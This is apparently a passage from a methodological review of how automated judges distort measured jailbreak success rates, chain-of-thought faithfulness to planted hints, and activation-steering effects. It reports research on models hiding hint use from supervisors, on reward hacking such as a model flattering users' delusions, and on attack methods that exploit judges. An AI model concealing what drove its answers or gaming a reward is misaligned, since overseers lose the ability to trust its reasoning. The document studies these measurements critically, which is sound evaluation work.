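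The judge may also be part of the attack. Some methods use a judge only for the final count. Others collect many answers to each request and keep the one a judge scores as most harmful, or use a judge's scores as a training signal. Either kind of search also finds answers that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, as does keeping the highest-scoring of fifty prompts.

### How extra tries multiply a small error

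Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and neither of two attacks ever gets a harmful answer. The first attack tries once per request, so its judged success rate will be 1%. The second tries 100 times per request and counts as a success if the judge flags any of the 100 answers, which has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of happening. Switching from the first attack to the second would therefore appear to raise the success rate by 62 percentage points, although the true effect is zero.

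| Tries per request | False successes if the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers | If it wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The judge is equally accurate on any single answer from either attack. But the success rate counts requests, and among requests that never produced a harmful answer, the judge correctly scores 99% as failures with one try and only 37% with 100 tries. Its error differs between the arms only because they have different numbers of tries.

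The table assumes that the judge's errors on different answers are independent. If the judge instead misreads every answer to 1% of the requests and no answers to the others, the false success rate stays at 1% however many tries the attack gets. Real judges probably fall between these two cases.

Extra tries also raise the true success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study scored 88%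 on that chatbot with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

Giving both attacks the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the judge's error. If each attack gets 100 tries per request and the judge mistakes 1% of failed tries for successes, it would score about 63% of the requests that never succeeded as successes. This would happen for both attacks and would hide most of any real difference between them.

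### The *Coin Flip* audit

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argued that unreliable evaluations can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. Researchers from that paper later helped to check the judges against human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). This second paper tested five methods on four open-weight chatbots (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B and two sizes of Gemma), using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three of the methods, including sending the request unaltered, don't use a judge by default. Another selects among up to 10,000 answers per request, and the fifth uses a judge's scores as a training signal.

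A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored all the answers, and people labelled only answers that it had marked as harmful. They rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful, even if the chatbot's instructions wouldn't work in practice. By that standard, 1,437 answers (22%) were harmful, and StrongREJECT had wrongly marked the other 5,205 (78%). The paper's text swaps the two percentages.

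The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that half for each pairing of chatbot and attack were harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was below 60% and varied with the chatbot. On answers to unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Each pairing had about 137 answers on average, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, so the 45% is consistent with guessing.

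Accuracy also varied with the attack. One measure is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama's answers, the judge JailJudge reached 0.64 for one attack that doesn't use a judge, but only 0.48 for the version of that attack trained on a judge's scores. The drop is consistent with the training having found answers that judges misjudge. But attacks that use a judge can't explain all the variation, because the same chatbot's answers to unaltered requests were among the hardest for HarmBench's classifier to score correctly.

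Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the example they highlight, the correction moved the attack that selects among many answers from the highest success rate to the lowest.

### What labelling only flagged answers does to the result

The audit's conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip depends heavily on which answers people labelled. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and a judge flags 180 of the harmful answers and 650 harmless ones. It marks 93% of all answers correctly, though only 22% of the answers it flags are harmful. A second judge that gives exactly the same marks would also score 93% on all 10,000 answers. But on a sample of the flagged answers that is half harmful and half harmless, it would mark everything as harmful and score 50%.

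The four judges in the audit seem to make many of the same mistakes as StrongREJECT, though they are not copies of it. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges almost all agreed and were usually wrong. If judges share mistakes, removing the answers that the first judge rejected also removes many harmless answers that the others would have classified correctly. The selection can also make the other judges look more accurate, because it removes harmful answers that the first judge missed and that they might have missed too.

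The study by Wan and colleagues allows a rough check of how much such a selection matters. Its first author labelled all 1,040 answers that one attack produced from two older Llama chatbots, including the 918 that all eight judges had rejected. The table shows results for four of the judges, with and without those 918 answers.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged | Accuracy on all 1,040 | Accuracy without the 918 |
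|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 97% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 98% | 81% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97% | 78% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92% | 34% |

The last column assumes that none of the 918 was harmful. At most three were, because Llama Guard missed only three harmful answers in total, and counting all three would raise the figures by two or three points. The higher accuracies are no more informative than the lower ones, because harmful answers are so rare that a judge that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time on the full set.

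Llama Guard's agreement with people also depended on the sample in other checks. It agreed with them on 94.8% of 97 answers in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), but on 77% of 132 in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which deliberately included many answers that judges disagreed on.

The *Coin Flip* audit is therefore good evidence that, under these attacks, most of StrongREJECT's flags were false and a second classifier could barely distinguish them from the correct ones. It isn't evidence that the judges do no better than guessing on chatbot responses in general.

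The audit also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues didn't label rejected answers because nearly all would be plain refusals, and skipping them was a reasonable way to save money. In the invented example, only 20 of the 9,170 rejected answers are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain one or none. But without labels for rejected answers, nobody can tell a weak attack from one whose harmful answers the judge fails to recognise.

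The selection also affects the audit's finding that answers did not become more harmful as attacks were refined. People's ratings of flagged answers stayed roughly flat from the early stages of an attack to the late ones. But if the number of flagged answers rose from 100 to 300 and 22% were harmful both times, the ratings would be flat even though the number of harmful answers had tripled. The researchers acknowledge that filtering probably removed many refusals, which would explain why ratings were already fairly high at the start.

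### Why precision alone is not enough

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 answers that people had labelled whether or not a judge had flagged them. This makes it possible to measure both precision and sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall. The two are enough to work out how far a judge's count is off:

precision = harmful answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged

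sensitivity = harmful answers flagged ÷ all harmful answers

Dividing the second by the first gives all answers flagged ÷ all harmful answers, so

reported rate ÷ true rate = sensitivity ÷ precision

Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 answers were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The table compares a dedicated safety classifier with three small language models that Gao prompted to act as judges. The formula gives the reported rates.

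| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The classifier flags too many harmless answers and the prompted models miss too many harmful ones, so measured success rates for the same answers range from 3% to 53%. Multiplying a measured rate by the judge's precision removes the false flags but doesn't restore the missed harms, so the result equals the true rate times the judge's sensitivity. For the classifier, this is only about one percentage point too low. The prompted models' rates were already too low, and the correction lowers them slightly more.

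Gao recommends that every paper report a rate corrected for precision, but acknowledges that this correction doesn't fix low sensitivity. Dividing by sensitivity as well would recover the true rate, provided precision and sensitivity are both measured in the arm being corrected. The low sensitivities may not apply to larger models or better prompts, since Gao tested only small models and did not tune the prompt.

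Precision also falls when harmful answers are rarer, as in the detoxification example, so precision measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another. In Gao's data, the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers. With the same error rates, an attack that truly succeeds 5% of the time would have a measured success rate of 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 17%, because the classifier's precision for this attack would be 24%.

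Multiplying the success rate by the share of flags that are right can also overcorrect when an attack produces several flagged answers to the same request. If 22% of flags are right, a request with one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged answers and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request, but this helps less if the judge repeatedly misclassifies answers to the same request.

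A classifier's sensitivity can also differ between datasets. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97% of harmful answers in Gao's data, which came from the classifier's own validation set, but only 27 of 48 (56%) in the data of Wan and colleagues. The two studies used different human labels, so part of the gap may come from different standards for what counts as harmful.

### When the correction keeps a false difference

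Wan and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-2 and Llama-3 chatbots and collected 520 answers from each. Their results can be used to test the correction on a comparison, with precision measured separately for each chatbot. The corrected counts below include only flagged answers that the human labeller also considered harmful.

| Count | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22 | 26 |
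| HarmBench classifier, flagged | 23 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier, corrected by precision | 17 | 10 |
| OpenAI Moderation, flagged | 18 | 40 |
| OpenAI Moderation, corrected by precision | 7 | 6 |

The two chatbots hardly differ when scored by the human labels. Llama-3 looks much worse than the other chatbot when scored by OpenAI Moderation, mainly because the classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Correcting the counts by precision removes this false difference, although both counts are then far too low.

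The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-2 look worse than Llama-3, even after a correction for precision. It flagged 17 of Llama-2's 22 harmful answers but only 10 of Llama-3's 26, and the correction doesn't account for harmful answers the classifier missed. Most of the ones it missed from Llama-3 responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. These counts are small, though, and one person supplied the human labels.

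The same doubt applies to the reversal in the *Coin Flip* audit. The corrected ranking of attacks is right only if StrongREJECT catches a similar share of the harmful answers from each attack, which can't be tested with labels on flagged answers alone.

As with text labels, a judge that is equally accurate on two chatbots can still produce a false difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable chatbots gives attack success rates of 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each chatbot and each attack.

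Some papers argue instead that a judge's errors make their results conservative. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take audio, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that the judge, if anything, understates the defence's benefit. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* draws a similar conclusion from five false alarms and no misses. The conclusion holds if the judge wrongly flags safe answers equally often with and without the defence. If most of the 43 false alarms came from undefended models, the judge would overstate the benefit. The combined totals can't show how the false alarms were split.

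Large differences between attacks are more robust. Wan and colleagues also compared two attacks, and one was far more successful than the other according to all eight judges. On Llama-3, however, the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge. Nobody labelled the stronger attack's answers, so the study can't show which figure is most accurate.

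## Whether reasoning models admit using a hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering. Developers hope to supervise the models by reading this text, known as the chain of thought, but that works only if the text mentions what led to the answer. Researchers often test this by putting a hint into a question and checking whether the chain of thought mentions using it.

### What needs a judge and what doesn't

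The model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model picks B the first time and C the second, researchers conclude that the hint influenced it. A program can compare the two letters, so this part of the experiment doesn't need a judge.

Researchers then look at the reasoning the model wrote before it picked C. They call it faithful if it mentions that the hint influenced the answer, and unfaithful if it doesn't. The judge that decides this is usually a language model or a search for key phrases. Faithful reasoning in this sense can still be full of mistakes, since it only has to mention one known influence.

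In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two standard sets of exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. One hint only reordered the options, so there was no added text for the model to mention in its reasoning. With the other five hints, the models changed their answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases.

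Comparing letters can overstate a hint's influence, because a model that is unsure of its answer may change it without any hint. Suppose a model changes 6% of its answers between two runs of the same 500 questions, with the changes spread evenly over the other three options. About ten answers would then move to the hinted option by chance, and reasoning that left out the hint in those cases would wrongly count as unfaithful. Young set the models' randomness to zero, which should make such changes rarer. Researchers can also estimate how common they are by counting the answers that move to options the hint didn't favour.

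### Two judges on the same cases

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared two judges on these cases. One is a two-stage pipeline that first searches the reasoning for phrases such as "previous conversation" or "Stanford professor" and counts the reasoning as faithful if it finds one. If nothing matches, three language models vote. The other is a single language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which read all the cases.

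| What the hint tells the model (Young's name for it) | Cases | Faithful, pipeline | Faithful, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A tag in the question's data gives C as the answer (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects C (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
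| Someone got C from the answer key without permission (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Young also reports results for the phrase search alone, but they are inconsistent. The reported overall rate is 74.4%, while the rates for the five hints imply about 82%.

The pipeline classified 94.8% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as faithful, and Sonnet classified 74.8% as faithful. Both judged the same cases in Young's study, so the 20-point difference comes from the judges. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The gap between 74.8% and 39% could also be due to Young's more explicit hints or any changes to the model between the two studies.

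The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two judges, which is true only near the top and bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a wide interval of 0.16 to 0.90 because there are only 12 models.

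### A comparison that changes sign

Whether models appear more open about deferring to an expert or about exploiting a grader depends on the judge. When the pipeline is the judge, the measured acknowledgment rate is 16.7 percentage points higher for the professor hint than for the grader hint (97.3% against 80.6%). When Sonnet is the judge, it is 23.8 points lower (53.9% against 77.7%). Each gap is more than ten times its standard error if the cases are treated as independent, so a researcher who used only one judge would have had no statistical reason to doubt the result.

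The reversal comes from the judges' disagreement about the professor cases. The pipeline accepted 883 of these that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the pipeline rejected, so their rates differ by 43.4 points. Among the grader cases, the pipeline alone accepted 313 and Sonnet alone accepted 230. These nearly cancel, so the rates differ by only 2.9 points, even though the judges disagreed about 543 of the 2,829 cases. The difference between the hints therefore shifts by 43.4 − 2.9 = 40.5 points, from +16.7 to −23.8.

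An explanation may account for a pattern that appears with only one of the judges. *Lie to Me* uses Sonnet as its main judge and concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking. Young suggests that admitting deference may conflict with training that encourages independent reasoning. But with the pipeline, models acknowledge the professor hint more often than any other. Young's suggestion fits the earlier-conversation hint better, which has the lowest acknowledgment rate with Sonnet and the second lowest with the pipeline.

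Every model saw every question with every hint, so researchers can fairly compare how often each hint changed an answer. Comparing the faithfulness rates would not be a randomised comparison even with a perfect judge, because those rates cover only the answers that changed, and each hint changed a different set of answers from a different mix of models. Weighting every model equally shrinks Sonnet's gap between the professor and grader hints from 23.8 to 16.6 points.

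The same selection affects comparisons between models, so some apparent differences in honesty come from differences in which hints worked. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores 89.9% with Sonnet when every case counts equally, but 74.6% when every hint counts equally, because more of its cases came from hints that it usually acknowledged. Weighting hints equally also shrinks OLMo's lead over Qwen from 12.7 points to 3.1.

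### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young gives an example of reasoning on which the judges disagree. The model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet's instructions are to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it, and to reject a hint that the model mentions but then checks independently. Sonnet therefore rejects the example.

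The three models in the pipeline's second stage had the same instructions as Sonnet. But they saw only the cases without a matching phrase, so they could not reject bare mentions that the phrase search had already accepted. The search can even accept reasoning that decides against using the hint, because one of its patterns matches statements such as "I should not use this information".

Each rule suits a different purpose. A mention of the professor is a useful warning to a supervisor who wants to know what might have influenced the model, even if the model plays it down. But the same reasoning would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so the chemistry is probably not the whole explanation.

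*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses a different criterion for one set of hint cases. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning explicitly says that the hint influenced the answer. Reasoning that claims to have ignored the hint counts as unfaithful.

A careful person could usually settle the judge errors in the support-chatbot example, but here two careful people could agree on what every sentence of the reasoning means and still classify it differently. The pipeline's 97.3% could be an accurate rate of mentioning the professor, and Sonnet's 53.9% an accurate rate of openly relying on the professor. Researchers can't calculate sensitivity and specificity until they decide which property to measure. In social-science labelling, too, the choice of model and prompt can determine a finding. Human labels can expose the error only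 if the labellers and the researcher mean the same thing by the label.

Young attributes the gap between the judges to this difference in meaning, not to measurement error. The counts support that for the professor hint, but not for all the disagreements. In 722 of the 2,768 disagreements, about a quarter, Sonnet accepted reasoning that the pipeline had rejected. The pipeline rejects a case only if it finds no matching phrase and at least two of its three models vote against the case under the same instructions that Sonnet had. In these 722 cases, therefore, different models applied the same rule and reached different results.

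Sonnet and the pipeline may disagree partly because they saw different amounts of the reasoning. The voting models saw at most 4,000 characters of each text, while Sonnet saw up to 8,000, including the end, where a model might explain its final choice. OLMo-3.1-32B, the clearest case of Sonnet giving a higher rating than the pipeline, wrote some of the longest reasoning. But the smaller OLMo-3-7B wrote even more and Sonnet rated it lower, so length can't be the full explanation.

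Young's study shows that the results depend on the judge. But no person labelled any of the cases, so the study can't show which judge is more accurate, even for a single agreed definition.

### Checks against human readers

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a similar hint experiment on three small models and compared their judge's verdicts with their own hand labels. The two agreed 80% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases they labelled. The judge classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting, so on a typical sample, a judge that labelled everything unfaithful might have agreed with them about as often.

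Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this in more detail in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They rewarded a model's choice of the hinted wrong answer in two arms. In the first, they trained the model itself. In the second, they left the model unchanged and had another model write instructions that would earn the reward. They then measured how often the reasoning in the first arm and the instructions in the second revealed the strategy. A program checked whether the model followed the hint, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning or instructions expressed an intention to use it.

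Two people labelled 15 of the reasoning texts from the hint experiment, using the same instructions as the judge, GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with one of them on 14 texts and with the other on 13. The two people agreed with each other on 12, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Fifteen texts are too few to establish the judge's accuracy, but they suggest that the rule leaves room for disagreement. In one borderline text, the model wrote that the user had said the answer was A and that it would try to understand why. It eventually chose A without giving the user's opinion as a reason.

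Biddulph and Carroll also had a second judge, Claude Opus 5, evaluate 500 texts from each arm, drawn from the hint experiment and two other tasks. The judges disagreed on 4.2% of the instructions and 18.0% of the reasoning texts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least one judge makes mistakes more often in one arm than in the other. The judges could instead share more of their mistakes on the instructions than on the reasoning texts. On one task, a model learned to agree with the delusions of users who trusted AI. If Opus 5 is always right on that task, the share of reasoning that reveals the strategy, among the models that used it most, rises from 45% to about 75%. The instructions would still reveal it more often, but by a smaller margin.

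A judge may also be less accurate when the model's answer is wrong, and these hints are meant to produce wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared the judge GPT-4o-mini with human labels on 1,303 reasoning texts. The judge had an 83% chance of giving a random unfaithful text a higher unfaithfulness score than a random faithful one when the final answer was correct, and a 68% chance when it was wrong. Guessing would give 50%. If the same holds for hint experiments, a hint that makes more answers wrong also makes the judge less accurate in the arm with the hint.

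Those human labels measure yet another property, however. They come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which asked people to judge whether the reasoning reflected the model's internal process, with gaps, contradictions and missing steps as signs that it didn't. Readers can't see that process, so they may judge how convincing the reasoning looks instead. Angdembay and colleagues give an example in which a small Llama model answered E to a maths problem, but after a hint towards B wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the derivation would have had no reason to suspect that a hint was involved.

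### Testing the reasoning by changing it

Researchers can avoid some of these questions by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that their judge had labeled unfaithful and replaced all of it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases the reasoning did affect the answer, although it never mentioned the hint. But a misleading argument can affect an answer too, so this test doesn't show that the reasoning was a true account of how the model reached its answer.

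Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. Even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint, some of the effect passed through it. For instance, the hint may lead the model to write an argument for answer C, which then leads it to choose C. They therefore describe much of this reasoning as incomplete rather than unfaithful. A supervisor could find flaws in the argument but would not learn about the hint that prompted it.

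As further evidence that the reasoning texts are incomplete, they had each model answer the same hinted question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts acknowledged it rose to nearly 90% for one of the three models and stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, as in counts of successful attacks, but mistakes probably don't explain the increase, because extra tries hardly raised the rate for two other kinds of hint. A supervisor who reads only one text per answer would usually miss an acknowledgement that appears in one text out of 16.

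*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a model's internal activity, rather than a comparison of two answers, to determine whether the hint drove the answer. When the hint did, the reasoning of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 acknowledged it in only 23.1% to 28.6% of cases. Those percentages could still change under a different rule for what counts as an acknowledgement.

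## Steering a model and scoring its outputs with another model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations instead of its input. In activation steering, the treatment is a fixed list of numbers that they add to the activations while the model writes. A second model, the judge, then rates how strongly a trait such as evil or flattery appears in the text.

### How steering works

A language model processes text in layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer passes a long list of numbers, the activations, to the next. To find a direction for a trait, researchers record the activations for text that shows the trait and for text that doesn't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector v. As the model writes, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer:

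h ← h + αv

The steering strength α sets how hard they push, and a negative α pushes away from the trait.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for such vectors, which they called persona vectors. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure. A person writes a short definition of a trait, and a language model turns it into pairs of opposite instructions and a set of questions. With five pairs and 100 questions, each vector is the average of 500 differences. The researchers then steer the model on new questions and have a language model judge the answers. Such studies, including the original work on persona vectors, often use one score for the trait and another for coherence.

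Robertson and colleagues also derive the judge's instructions from the definition that produced the vector. This keeps the vector and the judge consistent, but both can reflect the same mistake. If the language model applies the definition of "apathetic" too broadly, the vector may produce answers that are merely brief, and the judge may count them as apathetic.

### What the intervention shows

A steering experiment gives strong evidence about whether the steering vector changes a model's answers. The same model answers the same questions with and without the vector, so researchers don't need random assignment. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the vector.

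A claim such as "this direction controls evil" goes beyond what the experiment shows, which is that the judge marked more outputs as evil. The judge may be mistaken. The claim also implies that this particular direction matters, although any large enough push may disturb a model's writing. The word "controls" also suggests that the model relies on the direction when it writes evil text without steering. A steering effect alone can't establish this, because steering can push activations outside their usual range, as *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges.

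### Counting "cold" and "sad" as evil

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, documented a case in which the judge was wrong about the trait. They proved for a simplified language model that the presence of a concept rises with steering strength along an S-shaped curve. To test this prediction on real models, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength. Google's Gemma 3 12B then judged, yes or no, whether each of the 384 texts at each strength expressed the concept.

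When the researchers steered the much smaller Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. They read the outputs and found that the early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly marked as evil. They wrote new instructions telling the judge to count a text as evil only if malicious harm or cruelty was its dominant meaning, and gave examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count. With these instructions, the early rise was much smaller.

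The original instructions had encouraged this error, because any word linked to the concept was enough, even if the text made no sense. That rule suits a theory in which a concept is a set of words, but it is a poor test of a character trait. When the researchers steered strongly towards "lying", for example, the most likely next words included "thieves" and "truth". A judge could reasonably link "truth" to lying, even though a model that writes about truth hasn't told a lie. Even the revised instructions for evil accept a string of words such as "blood guilt cruel punish hurt abuse revenge", so they still measure vocabulary more than character.

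The judge's error also depended on the steering strength. In the simplified model, words outside the target concept reach their highest probability at lower strengths than words within it. "Cold" and "sad" may have followed this pattern, becoming common under moderate steering and then being replaced by words such as "murderous" as the strength increased. People who checked the judge only at high strengths would have found a lot of violent language and few errors.

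The dip alerted the researchers to the problem because their theory had not predicted it. If the false positives had kept rising with steering strength, they could have produced a smooth curve that seemed to confirm the theory. The study had another possible source of shared error, because Gemma 3 12B both judged the outputs and wrote the texts that defined the evil direction. If that model associates coldness with evil, its texts could push the steered model towards "cold", and it could then count "cold" as a success when judging.

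### A judge that knows what to expect

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, steered a reasoning model that often writes "wait" before it changes course. They identified directions that make "wait" more or less likely and tested four of them on 100 maths problems. GPT-5-nano rated how well the steered responses matched the intended behaviour, such as starting over or expressing doubt, on a scale from 1 to 100. The four directions scored between 31 and 83.

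The judge's instructions named the intended direction and showed both responses, labelled "before steering" and "after steering". The judge might therefore give credit for a hesitant phrase in the steered response that it would have ignored in the original. It also never scored an unsteered response in the same way, so nobody knows what score it would give if steering did nothing.

Troitskii and colleagues inspected some of the results and concluded that the judge tended to score too low, so they treat its scores as lower bounds. They may be right, but an informal inspection doesn't measure the judge's error rate. Their expectations could also have influenced their conclusion if they knew which responses were steered.

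A blinded judge would read each response separately, in random order, with no mention of steering, and would apply the same definition of the trait to steered and unsteered responses. If comparing two responses is easier, researchers can shuffle them and ask which shows more of the trait. They can also keep the original instructions but put a second unsteered response in the "after steering" position. If that response scores 40, a score of 40 for a steered response is no evidence that steering had an effect.

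Removing the labels may not hide which arm an output came from, because strongly steered text often looks odd. Some of the directions in this study made the model repeat "wait" over and over. Mixing in text from models steered in random directions or towards other traits can make the oddness less revealing.

Blinding the judge to which outputs were steered removes errors caused by its expectations, but not errors in how it interprets the content. The instructions that led Gemma to count "cold" as evil didn't mention steering, so blinding would have made no difference.

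### How three teams checked their judges

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to remove the part of a steering vector that makes a model easier to attack, while keeping the vector's intended effect. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. Danilov and colleagues steered individual features, directions that a separate network extracted from a model's activations, to learn how the model represents itself and the characters it plays. All three teams compared their automated judges with human raters.

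| Study | What the judge decided | Who rated | How they drew the cases | Result | Agreement by arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kasneci | whether the model refused a request | the researchers | 250 at random | 248 of 250 agreed | not reported |
| Gao and colleagues | whether a text was normal, showed the concept or was corrupted | one person | one per concept, plus extra cases chosen by the judge's label | 94% of 102 agreed | not reported |
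| Danilov and colleagues | whether a text showed a described effect | two people | up to ten steered texts for each of 25 random features, chosen by the judge's label | precision 0.90 and sensitivity 0.98 on 191 texts | steered texts only |

The near-perfect agreement in the first result may be weak evidence that the judge can recognize refusals, because refusals of harmless requests are rare. One unsteered model refused 0.5% of one set of harmless requests and 1.2% of the other. If refusals were about as rare in the 250 cases, a judge that never reported a refusal would also agree with people about 99% of the time. Both disagreements were about whether a refusal was full or partial.

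Li and Kasneci checked their judge, GPT-4o, on refusals but not on the traits they were steering. They used its 0-to-10 scores for traits such as power-seeking to support their conclusion that the repaired vectors keep their intended effect. For power-seeking in one model, the original vector raised the average score by 1.10 points and the repaired one by 1.11. If GPT-4o scored steered text one point higher for an unrelated reason, such as a more confident tone, that would account for most of either effect. To measure successful attacks, they used StrongREJECT, the judge whose flags were mostly wrong in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues.

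In the second check, about half of the texts were corrupted, and nonsense is probably easier to recognise than a subtle trace of a concept. The rater also followed the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the instructions as a person would, but not that the instructions capture the trait. A person told to accept any word linked to evil might also have marked "cold".

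Danilov and colleagues made the most careful check of the judge. Their two raters worked independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed on 93% of the texts. The researchers also weighted the cases to represent a random steered text. But the raters saw the judge's description of the expected effect and an unsteered text for comparison, so they were not blind to the arm or the expected effect.

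The judge wrongly marked the effect as present in an estimated 18% of the texts without it. This estimate comes from the judge's 92% accuracy on the weighted cases, its precision of 0.90 and its sensitivity of 0.98. Together, these figures imply that about 62% of the texts showed the effect and that the false positives made up nearly 7% of all texts. Nobody measured this false positive rate on unsteered texts.

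### How a judge that is 93% accurate can overstate an effect

Suppose a trait is present in 5% of a model's unsteered outputs and 20% of its steered ones, so the true effect is 15 points. The judge recognises 95% of the outputs that have the trait in both arms. Among those without it, the judge wrongly flags 1% of unsteered outputs and 15% of steered ones, perhaps because steering fills them with gloomy words. The figures are invented:

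| Per 10,000 outputs | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the trait | 500 | 2,000 |
| Outputs with the trait that the judge flags | 475 | 1,900 |
| Outputs without the trait that the judge flags | 95 | 1,200 |
| Judged rate | 5.7% | 31.0% |
| Judge's accuracy | 98.8% | 87.0% |

The judged effect is 25.3 points. Extra false positives in the steered arm raise it by 11.2 points, even though the judge labels 92.9% of all outputs correctly.

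A team that checked 250 of these outputs, half from each arm, would find about 93% agreement, close to the figures the three teams reported. Splitting the same labels by arm would show about 99% agreement in one and 87% in the other. The margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 6 points, so the team would have good evidence of a problem without collecting more labels.

Correcting an estimate with pooled error rates can make it less accurate. Across both arms, the judge wrongly flags 7.4% of the outputs without the trait. If the team applied this rate to each arm, the standard correction would raise the estimate from 25.3 to 28.9 points, further from the true 15.

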